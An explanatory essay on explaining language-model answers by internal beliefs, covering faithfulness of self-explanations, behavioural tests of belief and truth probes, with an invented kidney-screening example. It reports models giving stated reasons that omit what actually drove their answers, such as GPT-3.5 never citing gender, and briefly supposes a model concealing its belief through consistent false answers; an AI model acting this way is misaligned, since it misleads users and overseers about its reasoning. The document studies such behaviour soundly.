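# Explaining a Language Model's Answers by Its Internal Beliefs, and Judging the Explanations

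## What an explanation of a model's answer has to do

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. People now ask these programs questions they would once have asked a doctor or a lawyer, and they often want to know why the model answered as it did. An explanation describes what led to the answer, whether in the model or in the text it received. Some explanations appeal to beliefs, as when someone says the model recommended a test because it believed the patient was ill. "Belief" here means a state of the model that represents a claim as true, to some degree, and that guides what the model writes and does. Testing is needed to find out whether models have such states.

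People easily confuse two questions about any explanation of this sort: whether it is true of the computation that produced the answer, and whether it convinces the people who read it.

### From text to answer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called the feed-forward block transforms the result. Both add their output to the running list. In a simplified version of the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

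$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the list of numbers at one position in the text after layer $l$. This list is called an activation, and it represents the model's state at that layer and position. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. When a model answers "yes" to a medical question, the "yes" is a token drawn this way. The model computes new activations for each input, while its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

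Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Every token the model writes goes back in as input, so the written steps can shape the answer, but they aren't guaranteed to. A self-explanation is any account a model gives in words of why it answered as it did, including the chain of thought and any reason it gives after the answer.

Researchers also look at the activations directly. To build a probe for truth, for example, they run many true and false sentences through the model, save the activations at some layer and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about truth. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe gives no evidence that the model uses that information. Steering changes the activations during a run. A researcher finds a direction $u$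 in the space of activations, such as the one separating cheerful from gloomy text, and replaces an activation $x$ with $x - \alpha u$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In one experiment that the primer describes, this reversed the sentiment of the model's text.

### An invented patient

Suppose a clinic asks a model whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. The patient is 71, with a blood pressure of 150/95 and normal blood sugar. The model recommends the test and gives the high blood pressure as the reason.

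Someone at the clinic then runs the question many times with small edits to the record. The model recommends the test in 90% of runs on the original record, 88% when only the blood pressure is lowered to 120/75, and 95% when the blood sugar is raised into the diabetic range. When the blood pressure is back at 150/95 and the age is changed to 41, it recommends the test in 20% of runs. So the answer depended heavily on the patient's age and hardly at all on blood pressure, the reason the model gave. A doctor reading that reason would have no cause to suspect it, because age and high blood pressure both raise the risk of kidney disease.

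A model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

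A patient's age can also change a model's medical answers. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) gave six models spoken input, and four of them recommended surgery at significantly different rates depending on the patient's age. When the models reasoned in writing first, five of them did so, although the average difference fell from 4.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

### Four explanations of one answer

Here are four things one might offer the clinic as an explanation.

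| Explanation | For the invented patient | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | "The model took it that the patient probably has the disease." | The model held that belief, to about that degree, and the belief led to the recommendation. |
| An internal mechanism | "Attention in the middle layers carried the age forward and raised the score of 'yes'." | Those parts did this in this run, and blocking them would change the answer. |
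| The model's stated reason | "The blood pressure is high." | The blood pressure made a real difference, and nothing left out made a much bigger one. |
| A predictive rule | "The model recommends the test for patients over 60." | The rule matches the model's answers for patients who played no part in building it. |

The mechanism in the second row might be the process by which the model comes to hold the belief in the first, in which case both explanations are true and differ only in vocabulary. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), separates behavioural interpretability, which works from a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which looks at what happens inside. The predictive rule is behavioural, so it only has to predict the model's outputs from its inputs. If nearly all the clinic's patients over 60 also take several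 medicines, then "recommends the test for patients on several medicines" would predict the model's answers about as well as the rule about age, but perhaps only one of the rules, or neither, describes what the model responds to.

A rule that predicts a model's choices well can also conflict with the model's stated reason for them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a weighted sum of the attribute differences to one set of choices, and this rule matched the models' choices on new pairs 80.4% of the time. The attribute the model named was the decisive one under the rule only 61.0% of the time.

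That gap probably overstates the problem. Freedman and Toni take the decisive attribute from the option the rule *predicts*, so when the rule gets the choice wrong, the two attributes will tend to disagree too. If they disagreed in all of those cases, agreement in the rest would be about 76%. Freedman and Toni also note that the rule is only a reconstruction. Even with 76% agreement, though, many stated reasons wouldn't fit the pattern of the model's own choices.

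*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested belief explanations directly on a case much like the invented one. It asked models about kidney-disease testing for real patients from a United States health survey, then checked whether a single number, read as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, could account for its answers to many differently worded questions. For the most capable models, that number largely accounted for the answers.

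### Faithful, plausible, persuasive

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They note that some authors use "persuasiveness" to mean plausibility, but the word is worth keeping for a separate quantity: how much an explanation raises a reader's acceptance of the *answer*, right or wrong.

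The blood-pressure reason is plausible but unfaithful. Whether it is persuasive depends on the doctor. A doctor who thinks a single high reading is weak grounds for a test may find it plausible that the model relied on the reading, and therefore discount the recommendation.

If the explanation were instead "the answer depended on the patient's age, and the blood pressure made almost no difference", it would be faithful. But a doctor who expects any competent adviser to consider blood pressure might refuse to believe it, and would be unlikely to view the test more favorably because of it.

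An explanation can easily make a recommendation more persuasive without being convincing itself. Suppose the doctor receives the recommendation with two pages of coefficients from an unrelated calculation. The doctor can't follow them, so they aren't convincing as an explanation of anything, but the doctor may accept the recommendation more readily because someone seems to have done the calculations.

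Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They also argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on human judgment, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

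Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the invented patient's kidneys turn out to be healthy and the test was a waste of money, the explanation "The age moved the answer" is just as faithful. Faithful explanations of wrong answers are the most useful kind for finding out why a model goes wrong.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* that the reasons models give tend to be less accurate for right answers than for wrong ones. They gave six models 150 questions from medical licensing exams, had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer, and then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was 21.2% when the model had answered correctly and 39.8% when it had not.

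This evidence is weaker than it looks. Exam questions contain many clues that point to the same answer, so a model may well rely on one clue and still give the same answer without it. And if a model's answer is unstable, almost any deletion may change it, whether or not the deleted text is relevant. Consistent with this, Bolla and colleagues found that the more often a model gave the same answer when they repeated the question unchanged, the fewer deletions changed that answer. Their test therefore partly measured how stable the model's answer was.

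### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue from this that any method of explanation will fail to match the model's computation on some inputs. Every method would therefore fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading how faithful a method is instead. A method might be faithful enough for some models, tasks or inputs and not for others. For example, the invented model's stated reasons might be accurate for patients under 50 and go wrong only for older ones.

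Matton and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a model's explanations by estimating two quantities for each concept in a question. The concept's effect is how far the model's answer probabilities shift when an edit changes that concept alone (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over edits). Its mention rate is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between effect and mention rate across concepts, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

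In the invented case, the run frequencies give effects of 1.36 for age, 0.002 for blood pressure and 0.017 for blood sugar. Here is how four invented patterns of explanation would score.

| Pattern of explanation | Names age | Names blood pressure | Names blood sugar | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never names age | 0% | 90% | 30% | −0.76 |
| Names age half the time | 50% | 90% | 30% | −0.20 |
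| Always names age | 100% | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Seldom names anything | 10% | 1% | 2% | 1.00 |

The first three rows come out as one would want, but the last row shows a problem with the measure. A correlation depends only on the relative pattern, so a model that leaves out the decisive factor nine times in ten can still get a nearly perfect score if it leaves out everything else even more often. A graded measure is still more useful than a verdict of "unfaithful", provided its users understand what it measures.

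### What a belief explanation commits to

Someone who tells the clinic "the model recommended the test because it believed the patient probably has kidney disease" is claiming that the model held this belief, that the belief affected the answer, and that the explanation reports this correctly. Any one of these claims can be false even when the other two seem true.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a system to hold a belief, but having the relevant concepts active is clearly not enough. The question mentions kidney disease, so a probe would find that concept in the model's activations whether or not the model believed the patient had the disease. In a starker example from Chalmers, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Representing a complete proposition isn't enough either, because the model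 might only be supposing that the patient is ill to work out what would follow.

A model can also recommend a test without thinking the disease likely. If missing a case is twice as bad as ordering a needless test, it makes sense to test whenever the probability of disease exceeds one third. A model that put the probability at 0.4 would recommend the test, and that degree of belief might well be what produced the recommendation, even though the model would not think the patient was probably ill.

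It is harder to establish that the belief affected the answer, and the clinic's edits don't show this. The patient's age may have raised the model's degree of belief in the disease, and that belief may have produced the "yes". Or the model may have learned to recommend tests for old people, so that the age led directly to the answer and the belief, though present, had no effect. Changing 71 to 41 would flip the recommendation in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to leave the patient's record alone and change the belief inside the model. Steering is a way to do this.

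An explanation also has to report the belief accurately. Even when the model held the belief and the belief produced the answer, an explanation can misstate how strongly the model held it or give the wrong reason for it. In the invented case, "The model thought the patient probably had kidney disease, because of the high blood pressure" would be half true. The model would have held that belief, and the belief would have affected the answer, but the explanation would still mislead the doctor about what the model would recommend for a 41-year-old with the same blood pressure.

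## Inferring a belief from what the model says and does

The easiest evidence to gather about a model's beliefs is its behaviour. Anyone who can send a model questions can check whether its answers fit together as they would if it believed a particular claim. How much this shows about the model's beliefs depends on which account of belief is right.

### Prediction or representation

A person can predict a chess program's next move more easily by treating the program as a rational agent than by studying its code. They work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the intentional strategy, and argues that any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts is a believer. On this view, called interpretationism, such a system believes a particular claim if the claim belongs to the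 most predictive interpretation of its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to language models. On their version, which Smolin and Wilder take as their starting point, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

One objection is that this makes beliefs too easy to attribute. Dennett raises it himself with the example of a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. It should then stay put, which it does. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs to match, so attributing them gave us no new predictions. Wilder, in a blog post about beliefs in language models, adds that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires can rationalize any behaviour.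 So before looking at the model's answers, an observer needs to set a standard for what a rational agent would believe and do.

Representationalists require more than prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains their view, someone believes a claim if they have an internal representation of it that plays the right role, such as being available for drawing inferences and making plans. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), belief requires having an internal state of *believing*, not just carrying information.

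Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a case in which a user mentions a personal detail and the model refers to it later in the conversation. An interpretationist might conclude from this alone that something in the system formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for a representation of that detail that plays a part in the processing.

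The encyclopedia's example of Rudolfo supports interpretationism. Rudolfo is an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves just as a human would. It seems natural to say that he believes tax returns are due in April, even though nobody knows what is inside his head. However, according to the encyclopedia, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept the representational picture.

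This dispute matters less for judging an explanation than one might expect, because both sides can treat successful prediction as evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that even if you only give interpretationism some chance of being right, behaviour that is easiest to explain by beliefs should make you somewhat more confident that the model has them. The two views disagree about whether a model has beliefs when its answers are highly predictable but no suitable representation is found inside it.

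### Early tests of consistency

The simplest behavioural test is to ask the same thing twice in different words. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) ran this test on models of about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. For example, they asked which team Ali Kanaan plays for, and then which team he is associated with. The models gave the same answer to both wordings 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% of the time on another.

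The second figure probably makes the models look less consistent than they were, because some questions in that set have several correct answers. For example, a model asked which award a person has received would count as inconsistent if it named a different correct award each time. In the first set, which is more informative, consistency was 91.8% when the model's original answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. One natural reading is that the models had something like a belief about the facts they had learned and were guessing about the rest.

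Hase and colleagues also tested logical consistency, using pairs of statements in which the first implies the second, such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain." When the models classified the first statement correctly, they got the second right 85.6% of the time. A consistent model that classifies the second statement as false should also classify the first as false, but the models did so only 16.5% of the time. This suggests that they mostly classified each statement separately, and that the 85.6% came largely from getting many individual facts right.

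Hase and colleagues then drew "belief graphs." They retrained a model just enough to reverse its answer to one claim, checked which of its other answers changed, and drew an arrow from the first claim to each of those. Doing this for 10,444 claims produced 1.88 million arrows, or about 180 per claim. They could see no reason why some claims were connected and others weren't, and described the pattern as essentially random. But retraining is a crude way to change a belief, and some of the arrows may reflect unintended damage to the weights. They concluded that their models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

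Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, used the same kind of material on larger models. When a model accepted that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird, they checked whether it also accepted that blackbirds have wings. Some models were consistent, but there was no clear trend with size. As Ward and colleagues acknowledge, multiple-choice questions give a narrow view of belief. They only show whether a model's statements agree with each other. A belief should also show up in what the model *does*, for example in whether it recommends a test.

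### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's experiment covers both statements and decisions. They took 500 cases from each of three domains. The first was the kidney-disease screening already described. The second was Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model read about two conditions of a social-science experiment and had to judge which would produce the higher average result. Each case has one yes-or-no unknown: whether the patient has the disease, whether the player is a werewolf, or whether condition A comes out higher.

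They asked the model 16 differently worded questions about each case. Three asked how likely the disease was, with the answer given as a number between 0 and 1, a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five probability ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One asked only whether to screen the patient. Four gave a threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%", four offered a bet on the disease, and four stated how much worse it is to miss the disease than to screen a healthy patient.

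The decision questions come in matched sets. If a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a needless test, the threshold for testing is $1/(r+1)$, or one third, as before, when $r = 2$. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above that same one third. So a model that follows its instructions should treat the three versions alike.

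Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 of the model's answers to a given case depend on a single hidden number $z$, the model's degree of belief. This assumption rules out some patterns of answers, because they required that a higher $z$ always make the model more likely to act, whatever the wording. They also required the probabilities the model reports to average out to $z$. Using most of the cases, they estimated how each type of answer depends on $z$. For each remaining case, they inferred $z$ from the three probability reports alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions alone and predicted the reports.

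For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ordered about 80 to 95% of the pairs of cases where the model's answers differed (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), whereas guessing would order 50% correctly. The predictions also accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers ($R^2$). This is a large share because each answer was a single random draw, so even perfect knowledge of $z$ would leave some variation unexplained. Less capable models scored much lower on both measures. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, or letting answers depend on $z$ in more complicated ways, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

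For the best models, the single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance (measured as concordance above chance) that all the other answers together provided. An observer who wants to know how likely a capable model considers a disease can therefore ask it directly, and hardly needs the other questions. With weaker models, the reported probability was a much poorer guide.

### The kidney question worked through

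In this first analysis, Smolin and Wilder had already seen how the model responds to each wording in other cases. For a harder test, they used one formula for every decision with a stated threshold, bet or cost:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}\,z - \text{logit}\,\tau]$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The threshold $\tau$ is the probability above which acting is the better choice under the instructions. $\alpha$ measures any general tendency to act or not act, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the model responds to the gap between its degree of belief and the threshold.

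Suppose that for the invented 71-year-old patient, $z$ is 0.6, $\tau$ is one third, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 3. The odds for $z$ are 1.5, and their logarithm, the logit, is 0.405. The odds for $\tau$ are 0.5, and the logit is −0.693. The difference between the logits is 1.099, and three times that is 3.296, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1. So the model recommends the test about 96% of the time. If $\beta$ were 1, it would recommend the test only 75% of the time. If $z$ were exactly one third, the rate would be 50% for any $\beta$.

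The example also includes a younger patient, for whom $z$ is 0.15. The table compares this formula's answers with those of an invented incoherent model.

| Question | Coherent model, older patient | Coherent model, younger patient | Incoherent model, older patient | Incoherent model, younger patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the disease? | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Test if the probability is at least 10%? | over 99% yes | 80% yes | 85% yes | 30% yes |
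| Test if the probability is at least one third? | 96% yes | 4% yes | 20% yes | 75% yes |
| Test if a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test? | 96% yes | 4% yes | 70% yes | 70% yes |
| Take a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not? | 96% yes | 4% yes | 35% yes | 90% yes |

Anyone who knows the formula and the first row could fill in the rest of the coherent model's columns. The incoherent model rates the older patient as much more likely to be ill, but it agrees far more often to bet on the younger one. No pair of values for $z$ can reproduce this, because the patient with the higher $z$ should get more "yes" answers in every row. One could still predict this model's answers by memorizing how it responds to each patient and each wording, but attributing a belief to it would not help.

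Smolin and Wilder tested the formula on new wordings by fitting it to two of the three framings (thresholds, bets and costs) and predicting decisions in the third. They tested it on new subjects by fitting it to two domains and predicting decisions in the third. They also combined the two tests, for example by predicting bets about kidney disease from only threshold and cost decisions about werewolves and social science. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly, and $R^2$ was still roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For less capable models, accuracy dropped well below its level when the observer knew the model's habits with each wording.

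This is the strongest behavioural evidence for belief so far, because one number per case predicts a type of decision the observer has never seen the model make. Attributing beliefs to the lectern was useless because it predicted nothing new. The evidence here covers only isolated decisions about a single yes-or-no unknown.

### When the answers contradict each other

Suppose a model says that a patient has a 60% chance of being ill, and then turns down the two-to-one bet. With the values above, a model that believed the 60% figure would still turn down the bet about 4% of the time, so a single refusal could easily be noise rather than a contradiction.

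Suppose instead that the model turns down the bet nearly every time because $\alpha$ is −6 for bets and 0 for everything else. It would accept the two-to-one bet on this patient only 6% of the time, and $z$ would have to be about 0.79 for it to be as likely to accept as to refuse. Yet for a patient with $z$ at 0.9, it would accept 94% of the time. An observer who knows that the model is reluctant to bet can therefore still use its degree of belief to predict how it bets.

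Smolin and Wilder found such shifts in weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed another way. The shifts had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder don't call the shifts irrational, since a risk-averse agent would also be wary of bets. They suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities to compare with a threshold.

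I think this is right as far as it goes, but it can be pushed too far.

If every wording may have its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, almost no contradiction counts against belief, and attributing beliefs to the model starts to resemble attributing them to the lectern. Tests on unfamiliar wordings matter for this reason. An observer can use a weak model's degree of belief to predict which patients it will favour, but not what it will decide under a new wording. The incoherent model's pattern would count against belief altogether, because even the order of the patients changes from one question to the next.

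In such cases there may be no fact about what the model really believes. Dennett argues this about people who seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. When the intentional strategy doesn't clearly settle what they believe, he thinks there is no further fact that would. A stricter realist would insist that these people do have particular beliefs, which can't be identified with this strategy.

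Consistency across separate questions also doesn't guarantee consistency as a conversation goes on. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as the text it is given gets longer. They used multiple-choice questions for which any option could be correct, so that a model couldn't score well just by being good at the task. Larger size alone didn't improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. These results are a reason not to assume that a capable model will keep the same belief through a long exchange. They don't contradict the findings of Smolin and Wilder, who ranked models by capability and asked about isolated decisions.

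### Who holds the belief

"The model believed the patient was ill" could be a claim about the weights, which are the same for every user. It could be about the model in one conversation. Or it could be about a persona, a stable character the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant that most chatbots present.

The weights are an awkward candidate for the thing that has the beliefs, because the same weights can produce very different behaviour in different conversations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context easily modifies a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A single conversation is more uniform, but users can sometimes prompt a model into a different character halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin argue that personas could help, since a model that keeps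 to one persona behaves more consistently within and across conversations. They cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true claims from false ones depended on the persona. If that holds generally, a belief might belong to the assistant persona and not to another character produced by the same weights.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's beliefs vary between conversations. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain without being told to settle on a number. For each case, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times starting from each one. In the kidney example, one piece of reasoning might focus on the patient's age and lead to answers near 0.7, while another might focus on the normal blood sugar and lead to answers near 0.5.

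About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had started from. This share doesn't show how far apart the answers were. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from answers that followed one piece of reasoning and used it to predict answers that followed another piece about the same case. The predictions were usually still informative, but they were generally better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning.

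So a model's degree of belief depends partly on its weights and partly on its reasoning in a particular conversation. An explanation of one recommendation to the clinic should therefore refer to the belief the model had in that run. Asking a fresh copy how likely the disease is gives useful evidence about that belief, but the copy's reasoning may have led it to a different probability. The experiment didn't vary the persona. A further test could give the model different roles and check whether a $z$ inferred under one role predicts its answers under another.

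### What behaviour alone leaves open

A decision depends on what an agent wants as well as what it believes. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they don't want to get wet. Likewise, in the formula, a model with $z$ at 0.6 and a threshold of one third recommends the test as often as a model with $z$ at 0.43 and a threshold of 0.2. If the question doesn't state a threshold, an observer can't tell from the decision which of these is right. Smolin and Wilder address this by tying the scale of $z$ to the probabilities the model reports, but this method is only as reliable as those reports. If a model consistently overstated its degree of belief, its decisions would seem to follow the wrong thresholds, and an observer couldn't be sure whether the reports or the decisions were at fault.

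Inferring beliefs from behaviour can also miss a belief that never shows. The encyclopedia gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. If a model gave false answers consistently enough, in both its reports and its decisions, the inferred $z$ would describe the belief it was pretending to hold.

A well-fitting $z$ also doesn't have to be a belief about disease. Suppose a model scored every patient by age alone and used that score to answer all 16 questions. One number per patient would predict its answers very well. Smolin and Wilder checked whether the decisions contained information about who was ill beyond what $z$ already captured, and for highly capable models they found little. But the age-scoring model would pass that check too, because all its answers come from the same score. Its success on new thresholds would be harder to explain,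 since the score would have to work like a probability. Still, a score can do that without being about the disease in any richer sense.

Finally, coherent answers don't show how the model produced them. Dennett points out that even if beliefs and desires describe a real pattern in a person's behaviour, a matching pattern may not exist in their brain. Smolin and Wilder told the model to give its reasoning before answering, so in each run a capable model could write out an estimate of the probability, compare it with the stated threshold and answer accordingly. Its 16 answers would then agree with one another even if its activations contained no such estimate before it began to write.

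## Reading a belief from the model's activations

A researcher can look in a model's activations to find out whether it has an estimate before it writes anything. The usual tool is a truth probe, a classifier trained on the activations of true and false sentences. Truth probes are easy to build, but working out what they measure is much harder.

### Building a truth probe

About half the training sentences should be uncontroversially true ("Paris is the capital of France") and half uncontroversially false ("Penguins can fly"). Researchers usually save the activation at the last token, because only that activation can contain information from the whole sentence.

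The saved activation is a list $x$ of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself doesn't change. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The activation (1.5, 0.5) would give a total of 2.5 and a $p$ of 0.92, while (−0.5, 1) would give −2 and 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and $p$ depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies.

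Probes work much better at some layers than at others, so researchers usually train one at each layer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, correctly classified 94% of new, unambiguous statements as true or false after some preprocessing. In later layers the information either disappears or takes a form that a linear classifier can't separate. So even when a model gives a wrong answer, its earlier layers may have distinguished true from false.

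### Testing the probe

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences. One check is to test it on a topic that was not in its training data. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on five topics, such as cities and companies, and found that the probes did well on a sixth, such as animals.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that this check wasn't enough. The original sentences contained no negations, so they added negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about chance, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes were therefore not detecting truth. The result concerns particular probes on a model that is now very old, and it doesn't rule out a better probe.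 It prompted other researchers to look for directions that also work for negated and combined sentences.

Another check is to shuffle the labels. If a probe can learn to match random labels, its accuracy on the real ones may come from the probe's capacity to learn and reveal little about the model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) includes this control for probes that read DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the activations at many positions, reached 88% accuracy with real labels and 28% with random ones. Guessing among the four options gives 25%.

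The same experiment also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that the activations lack the information. A simpler linear probe with the same training settings reached only 32%. Someone who had tried only that probe might have concluded that the activations contained almost nothing about the answer.

### Contrast-consistent search

Truth probes need labels, so researchers have to train them on settled facts. But people mostly want to know what a model believes about unsettled questions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It is based on the idea that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, and that few other features have this logical structure.

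For each question, the researcher writes one statement that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". They then train a probe on both activations, which gives the outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$, to minimize the average of this loss:

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by returning 0.5 for every input.

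| Output for "yes" | Output for "no" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A probe that just detected the word "yes" would also do very well. To prevent this, the researcher first subtracts the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and does the same for "no".

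The table shows two other limits of the method. Swapping the outputs leaves the loss unchanged, so training can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Moving the outputs from 0.60 and 0.40 towards 0.95 and 0.05 always lowers the loss, even if the model's degree of belief is 0.6. CCS can therefore recover yes-or-no beliefs at best.

A more serious problem is that truth isn't the only feature with the right structure. Suppose each question is whether a particular patient has kidney disease. A probe could return 1 for the "yes" statement and 0 for the "no" statement when the patient is over 60, and the reverse for everyone else. Its loss would be exactly zero, but it would be detecting whether the patient is over 60. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss in this way. In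 practice the activations also have to encode the feature in a form the probe can read, but many features meet that condition. In their experiments, unsupervised methods sometimes found another prominent feature instead of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, and CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent.

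Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%.

One response is to demand more consistency. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) measures how far a set of probabilities lies from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. If a probe gives 0.7 to "the patient has kidney disease" and 0.5 to "the patient does not", the nearest consistent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. With a suitable choice of distance, the gap is 0.04, which equals the first term of the CCS loss. The measure also covers larger sets of claims. For example, the probability of kidney disease with diabetes and the probability of kidney disease without it should add up to the probability of kidney disease. Demanding this would rule out some probes that track something other than the model's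 beliefs, but not one that tracks what most doctors would say, at least if most doctors' opinions are themselves consistent.

### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four criteria for counting a representation as a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The examples of failure below use the invented kidney case.

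| Criterion | What it requires | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly right about things the model should know | Compare them with settled facts | The reading for "kidneys filter blood" is "false" |
| Coherence | Readings for related claims fit together | Negate, rephrase and combine claims | "The patient is ill" gets 0.7 and "the patient is not ill" gets 0.6 |
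| Uniformity | One way of reading works across subjects | Train on some subjects and test on others | The probe works for cities and does no better than chance for medicine |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | Change the representation and watch the output | Pushing it towards "ill" or "healthy" never affects the recommendation |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue for requiring accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and true beliefs do that best. An interpreter also needs simple cases to start from, just as someone learning an unknown language starts with remarks about rain rather than monetary policy. But accuracy can't be enough on its own, because in any usable set of facts, being true correlates with being easy to verify online and being accepted by scientists.

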